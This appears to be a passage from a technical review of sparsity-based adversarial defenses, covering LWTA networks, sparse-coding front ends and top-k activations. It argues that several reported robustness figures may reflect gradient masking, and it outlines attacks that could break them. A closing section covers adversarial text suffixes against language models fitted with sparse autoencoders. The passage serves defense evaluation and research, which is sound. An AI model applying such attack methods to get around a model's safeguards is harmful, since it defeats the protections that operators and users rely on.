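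| Width | Clean, ReLU | Clean, LWTA | PGD, ReLU | PGD, LWTA | AutoAttack, LWTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.04% | 87.00% | 49.24% | 81.87% | 74.71% |
| 5 | 83.95% | 91.88% | 54.36% | 83.40% | 81.22% |
| 10 | 85.41% | 92.26% | 55.78% | 84.30% | 82.60% |

The best earlier defense in the comparison had 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, and it used extra training data. A lead of almost 17 points, with higher clean accuracy as well, would be extraordinary. Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, so the high clean figures could also mean that the PGD attack used in training was too weak to change the network much.

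### Did the attacks average over the randomness?

Panousis and colleagues repeated the APGD attacks with EOT, averaging 20 gradients at each step. The widest network kept 82.55% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 79.00% with AutoAttack's other loss, the ratio of score differences. They called the decrease negligible and considered it further support for their method.

But an average of gradients can miss part of the slope, much as it does for k-WTA. (The following argument is not from their paper.) If $\xi$ stands for all the winners and $q(\xi \mid x)$ for their probability, the average output is $F(x) = \sum_\xi q(\xi \mid x)\, f(x, \xi)$, and its gradient has two parts:

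$$\nabla F(x) = \mathbb{E}_\xi[\nabla_x f(x,\xi)] + \sum_\xi f(x,\xi)\, \nabla_x q(\xi \mid x).$$

The sum on the right arises because the winning probabilities change with the image. Backpropagation with the winners held fixed omits this sum, no matter how many draws the attacker averages.

For example, suppose a block has values $2+t$ and $2-t$, and its units feed the next layer with weights 1 and −1. The output is $2+t$ if the first unit wins and $t-2$ if the second does, so its slope is 1 in either case. But averaged over the random choice of winner, the output rises from 0 at $t=0$ to about 0.30 at $t=0.1$, a slope of about 3. Two thirds of that slope comes from the first unit winning more often as $t$ increases, which the slope for a fixed winner leaves out. An attacker could recover this part by running the network many times at nearby inputs and comparing the average outputs.

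The paper doesn't specify how the published attack's code handled the draw on the backward pass, so it's unclear whether the attack left this part out. The smooth approximation would pass some of it through, but *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the same units, used such approximations only in training. The published attack also averaged at a single point, whereas the attack on k-WTA used 20,000 copies spread over a distance as large as the budget.

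AutoAttack isn't conclusive either. Its mode for randomized networks runs the two APGD attacks with 20 draws each and no gradient-free attack. Panousis and colleagues apparently ran this same test. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found AutoAttack ineffective against networks that transform their input at random. One reason is that the attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, but a randomized network may classify the same input correctly on the next draw.

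AutoAttack can greatly overestimate robustness. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of a classifier and trained only the denoiser, for at most one epoch and at a tiny learning rate. This masked the gradients even though every layer was differentiable. Score-based attacks still worked to some extent on a single such network, but not when the defense picked one of three at random for each query. On CIFAR-10, one of these ensembles had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack. The ensemble doesn't use competing or especially sparse activations, so it is no direct evidence about LWTA, but it shows that a randomized network can score above 80% under AutoAttack and still be easy to break.

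### What the earlier LWTA paper shows

The earlier paper makes hidden gradients more likely. It also tests a second source of randomness, which switches connections on and off with learned probabilities. The figures below are for one of its MNIST networks without adversarial training, under 500 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.3.

| Network | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 8.2% |
| Strongest unit always wins | 30.2% |
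| Strongest unit wins, random connections | 89.0% |
| Winner drawn at random | 90.0% |
| Both sources of randomness | 93.5% |

Competition alone raised accuracy by 22 points. Adding either kind of randomness brought it to about 90%, so most of the gain seems to come from randomness. The random connections also prune the network, which may have helped. The main text doesn't mention averaging over random draws in these attacks.

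On CIFAR-10, the network with random winners had 86.7% clean accuracy and 80.4% accuracy under PGD at 0.031, without adversarial training. Panousis and colleagues plotted the class scores during an attack and found that they changed only slightly and inconsistently. They took this to mean that a gradient-based attacker was "completely obstructed from successfully exploiting gradient information". Xiao and colleagues had drawn a similar plot for k-WTA and interpreted it just as favorably, but one would expect gradient masking to obstruct an attacker in the same way.

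Lucas and colleagues point out that an attacker can also exploit randomness by resubmitting an image that only occasionally fools the network until it succeeds. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed about 40% of the time. They recommend that anyone proposing a randomized defense also test a deterministic version. Fixing the random seed of an LWTA network would produce one, and its output would jump like that of k-WTA, so the averaging attack would apply directly.

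No independent attack on the stochastic LWTA networks has come to light, so as far as is known, only their proponents have tested the 82.60% figure. The 2022 review *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* reports the same AutoAttack figures, but it labels the networks "Ours", which suggests that it is not an independent source.

### Sparse-coding front ends

Sparsity in the input to a classifier has a better theoretical case. A front end that represents the image with a few large coefficients and drops the rest also removes any part of an $L_\infty$ perturbation spread over the dropped coefficients. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018) worked this out rigorously for linear classifiers. A follow-up, *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018), tested the idea with 1,000-step attacks, though only on simple datasets and small networks.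 *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) cites proofs that some forms of sparse coding are insensitive to input noise, as well as a theoretical bound on adversarial error for classifiers built on them.

*Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to CIFAR-10. Its front end cuts the image into overlapping patches of 4 × 4 pixels and compares each with a dictionary of 500 patterns learned from clean images. For each patch, it keeps the 15 largest coefficients, discards any of these below a threshold, and replaces the others with their sign times a fixed number for each pattern. A small network then converts the result back to the size of an image and feeds it to an ordinary ResNet-32.

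If each pixel value can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the coefficient of a pattern $d$ can shift by at most $\varepsilon \|d\|_1$, where $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the pattern's entries. Bakiskan and colleagues set the threshold at three times that. For a pattern with $\|d\|_1 = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the largest possible shift is 0.16 and the threshold is 0.47, so a coefficient of 0.30 can't reach the threshold and one of 0.70 can't fall below it. An attacker can change the output for this pattern only if its coefficient starts close to the threshold or to the cutoff for the top 15. This limit holds for every attack, with or without gradients, so it is evidence of reduced sensitivity. The output can still jump when a coefficient starts close to either cutoff.

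Without any adversarial training, the network had 85.45% clean accuracy and 37.33% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Adversarial training of the same ResNet-32 gave 79.41% clean accuracy and 43.27% under PGD. The front end did better than adversarial training on the other two perturbation budgets tested, with 60.47% versus 52.09% for $L_2$ and 47.13% versus 19.98% for $L_1$.

Bakiskan and colleagues put far more work into their attacks than Xiao and colleagues had. They replaced the thresholding with a smooth function on the backward pass, let gradients flow through the top 30 coefficients instead of the top 15, and restarted the attack 100 times per image. Going from 10 restarts to 100 cut accuracy from 46.89% to 38.43%, so the attack's success still depended heavily on its random starting points, and the true accuracy under attack is probably lower than 38.43%.

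Bakiskan and colleagues also tried averaging gradients over nearby images, which lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. This resembles the attack that broke k-WTA, but they averaged only 40 gradients, all within one attack step of the image, or about an eighth of the perturbation budget. A score-based attack that changed one pixel at a time succeeded on only 7% of images, and they acknowledged that such small changes don't affect the front end's output. Finite differences over the full width of the budget would be a much better test, but their paper reports none.

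The decision-based results may also overstate the front end's robustness. The boundary attack needed an average $L_2$ change of 3.04 to fool the front end and 0.88 to fool the adversarially trained network. Yet the white-box $L_2$ attack, with a budget of 0.6, lowered their accuracy by similar amounts, 25 and 27 points. The boundary attack may have been getting stuck at the front end's discontinuities.

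### Training for a few strong activations

*Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations* (Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow, 2022) moved the sparsity inside the network. In the first six blocks of a VGG-16, an extra training term rewards the strongest 10% of activations at each position and penalizes the others. Each block also divides its activations by their average, so that strong ones suppress weak ones, and then keeps only the top 20%. The last step resembles k-WTA, but each unit's values compete across image positions rather than with the whole layer.

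In the ablation study, models were trained on clean CIFAR-10 images with one component removed at a time. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attack budget is 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255.

| Network | Clean | Noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VGG-16 | 92.5% | 26.6% | 10.4% |
| Full method | 87.3% | 64.0% | 21.5% |
| Without the training term | 89.7% | 50.4% | 8.8% |
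| Without division by the average | 90.4% | 46.7% | 12.3% |
| Without the top-20% step | 89.9% | 37.5% | 3.7% |

The noise results suggest that the network is less sensitive to changes in the image, because adding noise requires no gradient. Cekic and colleagues also found that noise caused a smaller relative change in the values inside the network than in the standard VGG-16. But tolerance of noise did not guarantee resistance to attack. Without the top-20% step, the network tolerated noise better than the standard one but did worse under attack.

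That step, which makes the output jump, contributed more than any other to the accuracy under attack. Cekic and colleagues ruled out gradient masking because gradient-free attacks found nothing that gradient attacks had missed. As with the kernel machines, the strength of this evidence depends on the number of queries. The gain is also easier to believe because it is modest, but 21.5% accuracy at 2/255 is far from a working defense.

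*LCANets++* (2023) applies competition between units to audio, with less convincing results. Units in a layer suppress one another to produce a sparse code. At a budget of 0.03, PGD reduced the basic version's accuracy from 93.9% to 0.5%. The multi-layer version kept 56.7% under PGD but only 41.4% under one-step FGSM, and tripling the budget from 0.01 to 0.03 lowered its accuracy under PGD by just two points. The stronger effect of the one-step attack and the weak effect of the larger budget are both on the 2018 list of warning signs, so the 56.7% is weak evidence of robustness.

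### Top-k selection since 2024

Researchers still use competing or sparse activations to make networks more robust. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) describes earlier defenses that sum only the top-k channels in a convolution or replace ReLU with a top-k activation. It proposes its own defense, which uses sparsity indirectly and doesn't require retraining the network. In *ConwayNet* (2026), active units inhibit their neighbors by a rule inspired by Conway's Game of Life. This improved accuracy under random noise, mostly in shallow networks. For one small network, the advantage depended on the length of training, because the version without inhibition kept becoming more robust while the version with it did not. These results measure real sensitivity to noise, but as with the ablation by Cekic and colleagues, they can't replace testing against an adversarial attack.

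*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies top-k selection to language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the values in one layer as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, here up to 131,000, and passes the reconstruction to the next layer. The attacks add a string of text to a request. In both Gemma-2 9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping fewer features made transferred attacks less successful. Inserting the autoencoder in an early layer gave the most protection but could disturb the model's normal behavior, while inserting it in a late layer gave little protection.

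A steady relationship between sparsity and robustness can come from failing attacks rather than reduced sensitivity, as it did for Xiao and colleagues, who found one down to a sparsity ratio of about 0.1. Transfer attacks are an especially poor test here, because an autoencoder that changes the model's internal values could make an attack built for another model fail without making the new model harder to attack directly. Attacks optimized through the autoencoder at each level of sparsity would show whether the relationship holds.
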